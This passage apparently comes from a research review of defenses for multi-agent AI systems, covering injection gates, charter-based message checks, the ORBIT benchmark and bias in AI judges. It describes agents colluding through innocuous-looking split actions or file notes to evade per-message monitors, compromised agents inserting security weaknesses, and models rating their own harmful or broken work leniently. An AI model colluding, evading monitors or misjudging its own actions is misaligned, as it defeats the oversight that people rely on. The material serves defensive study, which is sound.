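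The "model" column combines several kinds of protection. The application also has a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rates each worker's answer for safety whether or not the gates are on. In 59 of the 84 attacks counted as handled by Qwen, the verifier had flagged an answer as unsafe. It also flagged answers in 6 of Qwen's 30 harmless runs, so a flag doesn't prove that the attack would have succeeded without the verifier. But if a developer relied on Qwen's score and removed the verifier, more attacks could succeed than the score suggests.

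The log can also attribute a blocked attack to a layer when the attack would have failed anyway. With ChannelGuard on, the log attributes all 90 blocked attacks on Llama to the gates, but all 90 had also failed without them. The log shows which layer acted first, but the only way to tell whether the application depended on that layer is to remove it.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Qwen and Llama were more exposed to direct injection than GPT-5 because they had no provider's filter. Their logs only partly support this. Azure's filter stopped 6 of the 30 direct injections on GPT-5. Even if all 6 had succeeded without it, GPT-5's attack success rate would have been 53%, still well below Qwen's 80%.

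### Checking messages against an agent's job

MAS-Guard, the Oracle system from October 2026, checks messages against a charter that the developer writes for each agent. The charter sets out the agent's role, the message formats it may use, the topics it may discuss and the capabilities it may have. A separate configuration lists which agents may write to each other.

In Kachuee and colleagues' example, an orchestrator asks one agent to get department statistics from a database and another to email a summary. Ordinary code can reject a message that goes straight from the database agent to the email service, because the developer hasn't allowed that route. If a message takes a permitted route but requests private records, a language model has to detect that the request goes beyond the task. MAS-Guard also puts model-based detectors inside individual agents to catch planted instructions and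 actions the user didn't ask for.

With everything switched on, the overall attack success rate was 4.2% to 8.8%, depending on the agents' model, compared with 27.1% to 30.9% without protection. Success on harmless tasks fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. More than half of the attacks in these totals targeted single agents, however, so *ACIArena* is a better guide to how MAS-Guard performs at handoffs. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Terra:

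| Checks in use | Attack success, all six benchmarks | Attack success, *ACIArena* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Fixed rules only | 26.4% | 22.3% |
| Detectors inside agents only | 7.8% | 23.8% |
| Model-based charter checks only | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| All three | 4.8% | 11.0% |

The detectors inside agents produced most of the overall improvement but did almost nothing against attacks that spread between agents. Using a model to compare messages with the charters cut those attacks by half. The fixed rules on routes, formats and capabilities made little difference alone, because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. Protection varied between models, and even with all three kinds of check, 26.6% of the *ACIArena* attacks succeeded on Grok-4.3.

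In one test, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number. The detectors inside the agents let it through, but the charter check blocked it. The charter checks also blocked a harmless request that contained only authorized information.

Good charters take work to write. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI coding agent write them from each benchmark's documentation and from sample cases held out of the test. For the privacy benchmark, the charters listed the allowed and forbidden information for every case. Few developers are likely to write policies that detailed, so an ordinary application might get less protection.

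### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

Fixed checks are much faster than calls to a verifier. A ChannelGuard gate takes about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while each verifier call in the same application took about 2 seconds, and every worker's answer required five of them. Blocking an attack at the start also avoids the later model calls, so ChannelGuard made direct-injection runs about four times as fast on Qwen and three times as fast on Llama. Harmless requests don't get this speedup.

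Fixed checks are also easier to predict and audit. ChannelGuard records the score and the matching phrase for every block, so a developer can see exactly why it happened. A language model can give a reason too, but the developer can't be sure that a slightly different message would get the same verdict. Language models can also be slow to answer. In the tests, MAS-Guard gave its checks 45 seconds, and its design lets the message through if they run out of time.

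A predictable check can still be inaccurate. ChannelGuard blocked none of 30 harmless questions on Qwen or Llama, but a sample of 30 can't rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. The questions were also about general knowledge. A message that quoted a planted instruction to warn another agent about it would probably trigger the phrase list.

A classifier that understands meaning can catch reworded attacks that fixed checks miss. Hossain and colleagues also tried a Claude-based classifier, which stopped every reworded attack on Qwen and Llama, where ChannelGuard had stopped almost none. On GPT-5, 43% of the reworded attacks still succeeded. The classifier read only the user's request, so it would have missed anything that entered later through a tool. Hossain and colleagues propose combining a classifier at the input with fixed gates further along, but they haven't tested this.

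Some fixed methods can stop attacks without recognizing them. Kachuee and colleagues also tested FIDES, an earlier system that hides untrusted text from the planning agent and gives it a reference instead. With FIDES, only 1.0% to 1.3% of the *ACIArena* attacks succeeded, far fewer than with MAS-Guard, but success on harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 43.3% with GPT-5.6-Terra. FIDES also did little against a benchmark that included direct injections, where 39.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 44.6% with no protection. Fixed rules that control where untrusted text goes can therefore be very effective, but an application may need to use some of the text they hide.

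A harmful message may contain no instruction for a screen to find. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a collection of files and asked Claude Code questions about them. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted the forgery in 1 of 180 cases. When it had to rely on subagents running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 of 180. It never did so when the subagents also ran Opus 5. Explicit planted instructions failed in every setup where Wang and Mannby tried them.

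Such a record would contain none of the phrases ChannelGuard looks for, and the answer would presumably pass a charter check because it is relevant, in the right format and from the right agent. The forgery contained clues, including a date earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct. But Haiku reported the problems with the record's origin in only 96 of 180 cases, so the orchestrator often had no reason to doubt the answer. In a smaller test, requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40, and a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1 in 40.

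## ORBIT's test of message monitors against hijacked and colluding agents

ChannelGuard looks for text planted by an outsider, but an agent inside the application can also attack, alone or with a partner. In September 2026, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues released *ORBIT*, which lets researchers run both kinds of insider attack on the same task and test the same defenses against each. They found that monitors reading one message or action at a time stopped most attacks by a single hijacked agent but had no measurable effect on attacks by two agents working together.

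### How ORBIT sets up a test

ORBIT runs on Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models. A researcher chooses the agents, which of them can talk to each other, how much they see of one another's earlier work, and the task, attack and defense. Changing one of these while keeping the rest fixed shows how much it matters. In one comparison, users asked for something harmful on the web. Qwen3-235B, an open model, completed 17% of these requests when it worked alone and 36% when an orchestrator directed a team of agents running on the same model.

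The tasks come in five families:

- using websites, for example to write emails or fill in forms
- writing and repairing code, including real bugs in open-source projects
- operating desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard
- handling airline customers' requests within company policy
- dividing up limited resources, such as hospital supplies, software tasks or meeting times

The attack can be a harmful user request, a prompt injection, a compromised agent (one that follows an attacker's secret instructions) or collusion between agents.

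For most tasks, a language model reads the record of each run and scores every agent. An agent gets 0 if it refused to take part in the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without taking them, and 1 if it took them. The team's score is the average, which measures how far the attack spread. For example, a team of four scoring 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 gets 0.375. The attack success rate counts only runs in which the attack fully succeeded. In a sample of 100 runs, the model's judgments matched a human grader's 91% of the time. To measure lost usefulness, Hagag and colleagues run the same agents on harmless tasks and compare how many they complete with and without the defense.

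The resource tasks don't need a judge, because a program can calculate how good the outcome could have been. ORBIT uses two measures:

regret = (best possible total reward − actual total reward) / best possible total reward

coalition advantage = average reward of the colluding agents − average reward of the others

The hospital and software tasks come from *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an auditor needs to examine both conversations and outcomes. In its experiments, agents often agreed in their messages to collude but then acted honestly. Agents can also gain an unfair advantage without any suspicious conversation.

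### A monitor without memory and a guardian with it

Two of ORBIT's defenses use GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to give each agent message or tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.5 or higher, ORBIT deletes the message or stops the tool call.

Unlike the monitor, the guardian stores an agent's earlier messages, so it could detect the agent drifting from its task. However, it never compares two agents' histories.

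The other two defenses are a security prompt and isolation, neither of which judges individual messages. The security prompt adds a warning to each agent's instructions. Isolation uses a second model, which has no tools, to summarize outside content so the acting agent never reads the original.

### What the defenses stopped

The main experiment gave several GPT-5.4 agents different bugs to fix in the same software project. In one version, a compromised agent had secret instructions to add a security weakness while fixing its bug. In the other, two colluding agents each made a change that was harmless alone but created a security weakness when combined with the other. Hagag and colleagues ran 50 cases for each combination of attack and defense. The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

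| Defense | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, two colluding agents | Bugs fixed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) | 55.5% (47–64) |
| Security prompt | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) | 62.5% (55–70) |
| Monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) | 52.0% (44–60) |
| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) | 57.5% (49–66) |
| Isolation | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) | 46.5% (37–56) |

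The monitor and the guardian each cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, with an interval of 46 to 74 points. Against collusion, the monitor's estimated effect was zero, with an interval from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The guardian's memory made no visible difference to either attack.

Comparing 60 points with zero exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the colluding agents succeeded in only 30% of runs without the monitor. The monitor stopped five in six of the compromised agent's successful attacks. If it had done equally well against collusion, the success rate would have fallen from 30% to 5%, and the interval rules out a drop that large. It doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, such as a 14-point fall, which would mean the monitor had prevented nearly half of the successful collusion.

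The monitor blocked almost nothing in the collusion runs. Hagag and colleagues think this is because each agent's actions looked harmless individually. The monitor's instructions may also have contributed, since the published lists of warning signs cover direct injection, indirect injection and compromised agents, but not collusion. Better instructions might help, although the monitor would still read one change at a time.

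Isolation had the lowest success rate against collusion, perhaps because its summaries removed notes that the colluding agents had left for each other in the project's files. But the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

None of the four defenses worked against every attack. When users asked Qwen3-235B agents to do something harmful on the web, all four cut the attack success rate from 36% to between 7% and 10%. The security prompt did as well as any other defense on those web tasks, but it had no measurable effect on the compromised coding agent. When users asked GPT-4o agents to write malware, the success rate was 11.2% without a defense, 8.8% with isolation, and zero with each of the other three.

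The collusion result comes from one kind of task and one agent model. A second test, in which agents divided up software tasks, couldn't confirm it because colluding didn't benefit the agents even without a defense. In the version with an orchestrator, the colluding agents' average reward was 6.1 points lower than the other agents' (interval 0.5 to 11.8 points lower). Newer models didn't gain a stable advantage from colluding either.

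The attacks also followed fixed templates. A real attacker could adapt to the monitor, so the 60-point reduction is probably close to a best case. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger model than GPT-5 Nano would have detected half of a split weakness. Because the agents had instructions to collude, the results don't measure how often agents would collude without them.

### The cost to harmless work

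With the monitor on, the share of bugs that agents fixed fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the interval for the change ran from −9.0 to +2.0, so there may have been no loss. The monitor blocked at least one harmless action in 14 of 50 runs, though the agents usually recovered by trying a different approach. A hijacked agent can presumably try again too, since ORBIT tells agents when it blocks an action.

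Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced its false alarms from 27 to 3 but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

Isolation hurt performance more clearly, reducing the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 points (interval 4.5 to 14.0) because the summaries left out details the agents needed. It has this effect whether or not there is an attack, whereas the monitor interferes only when it flags something.

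### How acceptable messages can add up to harm

Suppose three research teams share a computer that is available for 12 hours each night, and each team has an agent that books time on it. An agent normally books three hours but may book up to six when its team has a big job. If one agent books six hours, the other two can still book three each, but if two agents book six, no time is left for the third.

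The agents for teams A and B are trying to make team C's project fail. Over 20 nights, each books six hours on five nights, which is typical for a busy team. But they choose the same five nights, just before team C's deadlines. Each request follows the rules and gives a believable reason.

A monitor reading team A's request has no reason to block it. A guardian with team A's full history would see five large bookings in 20 nights, which is also normal. The evidence appears only when someone compares the two teams' bookings. If the teams had chosen their five nights independently, the chance of all five matching would be 1 in 15,504. ORBIT's outcome measure would also reveal the harm, because on those nights teams A and B get six hours each and team C gets none.

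Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on what any monitor can do in this situation. They studied attacks that split harmful code into pieces and spread them across several agents. For a monitor that sees one piece at a time,

share of harmful pieces flagged − share of harmless pieces flagged ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, which measures how different harmful and harmless pieces look to the monitor. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. If *d* is 0.02, a monitor that flags 5% of harmless pieces can flag at most 7% of harmful ones. In the booking example, team A's requests look just like an honest team's, so *d* is 0 and the monitor can do no better than chance. A more capable model would not help. The same is true of a guardian if the agent's whole history looks normal.

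Splitting up an attack doesn't always make it hard to detect. In Hu and Wang's tests, an existing detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces contained suspicious traces, and fell to about 0.50, which is chance level, only when each piece looked like ordinary text. ORBIT's results don't show that its colluding agents were this hard to detect, because the agents may have left traces that a better monitor could find.

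### A monitor that sees every agent

ORBIT doesn't test the obvious solution, which is to let one monitor read everything all the agents write and do. Even its guardian looks at each agent separately. Other experiments suggest that this wider view helps, but often not enough.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that looks for attacks spread across user accounts. An orchestrator split cybersecurity tasks among agents in separate accounts, so that each conversation looked like normal technical work. The monitor scores each conversation, groups it with similar ones from other accounts, and asks a language model to review the group if evidence of an attack builds up. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.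 A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

This is a real improvement, but the conditions favored it. All the pieces came from one orchestrator working on one task, so they tended to resemble each other, whereas two colluding agents with different jobs might have little in common. The advantage was also smaller when there was more harmless traffic to search through.

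*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an orchestrator's own record contains every request it sent. Checking that record may be a simpler way to detect a harmful task that the orchestrator has split up. But this doesn't help if the subagents coordinate on their own, as ORBIT's colluding agents did through notes in the project's files.

Even a monitor that has every piece of the code may not be able to put them together. In one of Hu and Wang's tests, a monitor with all the pieces blocked none of 50 attacks because the code was disguised. A language model that tried to reconstruct the code blocked 6. A check that already had the decoding method blocked all 50, but a developer wouldn't normally have that method.

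In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on the same conversations but gave them different amounts of information. They placed two agents with a secret shared role in a work chat with one to five ordinary colleagues. The two had to identify each other without attracting attention. One monitor read each message in isolation, another kept notes as the chat went on, and a third read the whole chat afterwards.

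Only Gemini 2.5 Pro found its partner without advice on how to do so. It succeeded in 70% of trials with three agents and 37% with seven, compared with the 25% and 3% expected from guessing. At a 5% false-positive rate, the monitors caught between 17% and 45% of these successful pairings, depending on their design and the model they used. Monitors that read the whole chat still missed most of the pairings, with the Gemini monitor catching 22% and the Claude one 38%.

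The same two monitors caught 82% and 78% when the researchers had told the Gemini agents what kind of signals to use. A monitor tested only on scripted collusion could therefore seem much better than it is. Giving the monitors a description of the agents' usual strategies helped somewhat, but they still caught only 27% to 54% of the unscripted pairings. These percentages are based on about 45 successful pairings, in which the agents had identified each other but not yet done anything harmful. A monitor might detect them more easily once they began to act.

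A monitor may recognize a suspicious message and still not act on it. In a separate game, Kaushik and colleagues asked models to punish attempts to organize a theft. In their written reasoning, the models identified vague invitations as attempts to collude in 81% to 99% of cases, but they punished these less than they punished direct invitations. When they held back, they explained that the message could have an innocent meaning. The booking example has the same difficulty, because teams A and B might just have deadlines in the same weeks.

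Sometimes the conversation contains very little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that in 57% of attempts to rig a committee's vote, no colluding agent argued publicly for the chosen option beforehand. This is one reason some researchers instead use detectors that read a model's internal state.

Some designs combine messages with other records. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose an observer that maps which agents contacted each other, which tools they used and in what order. The map could show links that a list of messages would not show, but the only evidence for the design is two case studies, so its error rates on collusion are unknown.

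It may be more practical to check what the agents produce together. In ORBIT's coding task, a reviewer of the finished code would read both halves of the weakness together. In the booking example, a simple program could report when one team repeatedly gets no time. Neither check requires proof that the agents had an agreement, but a developer has to know which joint outcomes to look for and run the check before the harm is done.

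### Monitoring honest teams

Monitoring can work better when agents are honest but make mistakes, because they aren't trying to look normal. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use "rogue" for an agent whose confusion could make its whole team fail. They tested a way to detect the confusion early and give the team another chance.

In the main test, two agents play a detective game. One knows what the culprit looks like, and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone. A wrong accusation loses the game, so one confused agent can waste all the earlier work.

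The monitor measures how uncertain the model is when it names a suspect, without judging what the agents say. The model is more uncertain when it spreads its next-word probabilities over several suspects than when it strongly favors one. A small classifier, trained on earlier games, uses this uncertainty and the number of turns so far to estimate the team's chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the game starts again.

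With one restart allowed, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In another version, where all the agents had the same role and each knew different facts about the culprit, the gains ranged from 4.1 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for Llama with 14 suspects and two restarts.

Barbi and colleagues also tried a fishing game in which agents share a limited stock of fish. Since the agents can't put back fish they have caught, the monitor could only make them repeat their latest discussion. With the monitor, teams running on Qwen-1.5-110B kept the stock from collapsing in 55% of games, compared with 35% without it, but with only 20 games the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o teams prevented collapse in every game even without the monitor, and they used the fish more efficiently with it.

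In the two-role detective game, one restart made games about 1.6 times as long on average, and two made them 1.9 times as long. Part of the improvement might come from having another attempt, but the choice of when to restart also mattered. With Qwen, the team won 59.8% of games without the monitor and 70.1% with it. When the researchers used their least accurate classifier, the games were nearly as long, but the team won only 62.0% of them.

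Restarting only the agent that seemed confused didn't help, possibly because the mistake was already in the shared conversation, where it could mislead the agents again. Qwen's success rate with this method was 56.6%. In a review of 50 cases where the monitor intervened, 48% involved an agent sharing false information. Others involved agents repeating questions, forgetting facts or losing track of their role. In the remaining 24%, the researchers found nothing clearly wrong.

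The classifier must learn from examples of both success and failure, which may be hard to collect outside a game. It also relies on agents being uncertain when they are about to fail, but colluding agents may be quite certain of what they are doing, and they could try again after a restart.

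## Models that judge their own work leniently

Barbi and colleagues' monitor measured a model's uncertainty, but most screens rely on a model's judgment, often that of the model that did the work. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted proposed code changes that AI agents had written and AI tools had reviewed. The same product did both jobs in 208,145 cases, and a different product did the review in 45,269. Same-product review is therefore common, but a product can run on several models, so these counts don't measure how often a model reviews its own work.

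An Anthropic engineer who built a system for long coding jobs found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. Two biases could cause this: self-attribution bias, in which a model rates an action leniently because the conversation shows that it just took that action, and self-preference, in which a model favors its own kind of writing wherever it finds it. Starting a new conversation removes most of the self-attribution bias but not the self-preference.

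### The same action in two layouts

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action fixed and changed how the conversation presented it. A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's own. The researchers used three layouts:

- In the baseline, a new conversation begins with the action, such as a code patch, in the user's turn, along with a request to rate it.
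- In the previous-turn layout, the patch appears in the model's own turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn layout, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The monitor rates the same patch each time, so a preference for a certain style of code can't explain a difference between the ratings. The second and third layouts only imply that the monitor wrote the patch. To test stated authorship separately, the researchers reused the baseline layout and told the monitor that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it.

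The study used ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one coding task, the models fixed bugs in open-source projects, whose own tests show whether a patch works. In another, the researchers planted unsafe instructions in code comments and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails, fake support warnings and a simulated office where the agent could leak confidential documents. The monitors mostly rated correctness or risk on a scale from 0 to 10.

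In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when the context implied that the monitor had written the patch. The original approval rate could have been low, so this figure alone doesn't show how many bad patches would get through.

When GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes, its AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in the baseline layout, 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. At 0.99, a random broken patch gets a higher rating than a random working one about 1 time in 100, and at 0.89 about 11 times in 100. The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones, so the two groups overlapped more. If every rating had risen by one point, the AUROC would have stayed the same and a developer could have compensated by raising the threshold.

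Some individual ratings reversed. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline layout, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Reversals in this direction were 5 to 10 times as common as the opposite reversals.

Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whatever it was told about authorship. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before rating risky code didn't consistently change the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like one the model would have produced by itself.

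Nobody has established why models judge their own work leniently, but a lack of ability doesn't seem to explain it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a related "blind spot", in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when a user supplies them. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Forcing a model to continue with a word that usually introduces a correction reduced it by 89.3% on average, so the models could often find the error when prompted to look.

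### Why tests on stored examples look too good

Developers usually test a monitor on stored examples of good and bad actions, because these are easy to reuse and already labelled. The actions typically come from people or other models. To test a follow-up question such as "is that patch correct?", a developer would insert each stored patch into the conversation as if the monitor had written it.

Self-attribution bias is often weak or absent when a model rates another model's work. Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches from all the models, including itself, and ratings rose mainly when a model was rating its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in both self-attributed layouts, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated them. The full grid of models is better evidence than this comparison, which changes both the monitor and whether the monitor wrote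 the patches.

This could mislead a developer, as in this invented example. A monitor rates stored broken patches about 3 out of 10 and stored working ones about 8, so the developer sets it to approve anything above 5. In use, the same model writes the patches and then rates them, and many of its own broken patches score 6. The monitor approves them, which the developer could not have predicted from the test. In a fairer test, the model would write new patches, the developer would check them by running the project's own tests, and the model would then rate them in the layout the product will use.

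Small formatting differences can also distort a test with stored text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models recognize inserted text as someone else's. Inspect, the testing software that ORBIT also uses, could leave a hidden tag at the end of a reloaded message. On some datasets, removing these tags significantly changed how often Claude Opus 4.5 claimed the text as its own. Some models were also more likely to claim a successful coding run than a failed one, which makes it hard to tell whether they recognized their own work or were taking credit for a success.

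The bias can appear even in tests that use stored examples. Ratings shifted in the phishing and support-scam scenarios, which used only fixed actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. But on stored essays about moral dilemmas, the average rating moved in the model's favor for only three of the ten models.

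### Self-preference and the model family

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three models to identify and score summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was much better than the two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries. All three favored their own summaries most strongly over those written by people, which were also the easiest for them to tell from their own. The researchers found a link between a model recognizing its own text and preferring it.

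Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler explanation, that models favor text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words in a text. Model judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so it could favor that writing without recognizing it as its own. The explanation also suggests that a model would favor writing by related models, which is fairly predictable to it too.

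Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found such a family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, argue that the usual way of measuring it can give the wrong answer. They had judges from four families of open models compare answers in pairs. Suppose P(*j*, *c*) is the average share of support that judge family *j* gives to answers from family *c*. The obvious measure asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. But a judge from a strong family will then seem biased just because its relatives write better answers. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

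family preference of *f* = P(*f*, *f*) − average of P(*j*, *f*) over the other judge families *j*

Yi judges favored Yi answers by 7.6 percentage points, giving them a support of 0.497 when judges from the other three families gave them 0.421. Comparing how Yi judges scored Yi answers with how they scored other families' answers, which averaged 0.501, would miss this bias because Yi was the weakest of the four families. All four families favored their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points and by 6.7 on average. Controlling for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

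The preference weakens as models become less closely related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges rating student models trained on text from another model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. But family names aren't a perfect guide to relatedness. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that behaved more like themselves.

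### How much of it is favoritism

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Researchers can rule this out by looking only at cases where the judge's answer was worse, but even then the preference may not be bias. If a model got a question wrong, the question was probably hard for it, and it may be unable to tell which of two answers is right. It would then often choose its own wrong answer by chance.

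Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again:

excess self-preference = chance of choosing own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, about 23 points more than the 42.1% or so it gave other models' wrong answers. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no such bias. It gave its own wrong answers 35.5% and other models' about 35.2%, so almost all of the probability it gave its own wrong answers reflected uncertainty.

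Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control and attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Larger models tended to show more of the remaining self-preference, so the average could be a poor guide for a developer using a strong model as a judge. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

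Some judges are lenient with everyone. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three research agents reviewed 117 papers they had written. Each agent's papers got their lowest scores from OpenAI's Codex and their highest from Kimi Code, but Kimi Code didn't give its own papers its highest scores. A developer who looked only at Kimi Code's reviews of its own papers could easily mistake general leniency for self-preference.

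### What survives a fresh context

In a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar and colleagues compared how models rated their own patches and other models' patches in the baseline layout, and found that models showed minimal leniency toward their own. For code review, then, using a new conversation removed most of the problem even when the same model was the reviewer.

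Models can favor their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight judges showed this bias. For example, a judge might rank its own answer third when the others ranked it, on average, between fourth and fifth.

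Comparing how different judges rank the same answer keeps a model from looking biased just because it writes well. But the comparison can't show that the judge is wrong. A model that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly, more because it applies the same view to both tasks than because it favors its own work. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 positions, so removing names from messages is unlikely to help much.

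These two results may differ partly because the judging tasks were different. Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked answers side by side, while Khullar and colleagues' monitors rated one patch at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one answer or checked it against a list of requirements. A screen at a handoff normally judges one message, which is closer to the tasks where self-preference was weaker.

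Pombal and colleagues also used requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for its own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. On the coding tests, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all requirements correctly, but its errors were heavily concentrated in its own code. These ratios can't fully separate favoritism from cases where a model misread the task, which caused the bug and then kept the model from noticing it. On a simpler set of instructions, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias.

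*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference when models graded answers against a detailed rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Clear criteria may help, although Pombal and colleagues found that they aren't always enough.

It is also unclear how much a fresh context helps a reviewer find ordinary errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation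 did clearly worse, at 21.7%. An earlier version of the paper also reported that a fresh session clearly beat a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

Song's experiment may understate the value of a fresh context, because the model hadn't made the planted errors itself. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model judged its own mistakes.

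### Separating the sender from the screen

The simplest lesson for developers is to run the screen in a separate conversation and present the message as material to review. In the invoice example, it would be riskiest to ask the research subagent whether the install command is safe just after it recommends the library. A new instance of the same model could read the command, the user's request and the relevant web page without any sign that it had made the recommendation. Telling the model that another agent wrote the message wouldn't have the same effect, since stated authorship made little difference.

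Follow-up questions are tempting because the application can reuse the model's earlier processing of the conversation instead of repeating it. Some methods also depend on follow-up questions, such as "confessions", in which a model reports on its own behavior after a task. Khullar and colleagues advise developers who use follow-up questions not to rely mainly on tests with stored examples.

Many handoffs are already safer because the orchestrator usually receives a subagent's result as outside input, even if both run on the same model. The bias is more likely to matter when an agent checks its own result before sending it, or when an orchestrator approves a task it has just written. Claude Code's classifier avoids much of this risk because it never sees the agent's prose, but it could still favor models from its own family.

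Some general leniency also remains when a separate model does the judging. The Anthropic engineer found that a separate Claude evaluator would identify real problems, then reason that they were minor and approve the work anyway. To make it sceptical, the engineer spent several rounds comparing its judgments with their own and rewriting its instructions. This was still far easier than making the working agent critical of itself. This is one engineer's experience, and the post gives no error rates.

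The evidence for using a model from another family is more mixed. In a second experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) combined one fresh review by Claude with one by another developer's model. Together they found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. But the pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from combining different developers' models. The weakest outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a second Qwen model as an auditor raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when a false appeal to authority was misleading the judge. An auditor from another family did better than the second Qwen model on three of the four biases tested.

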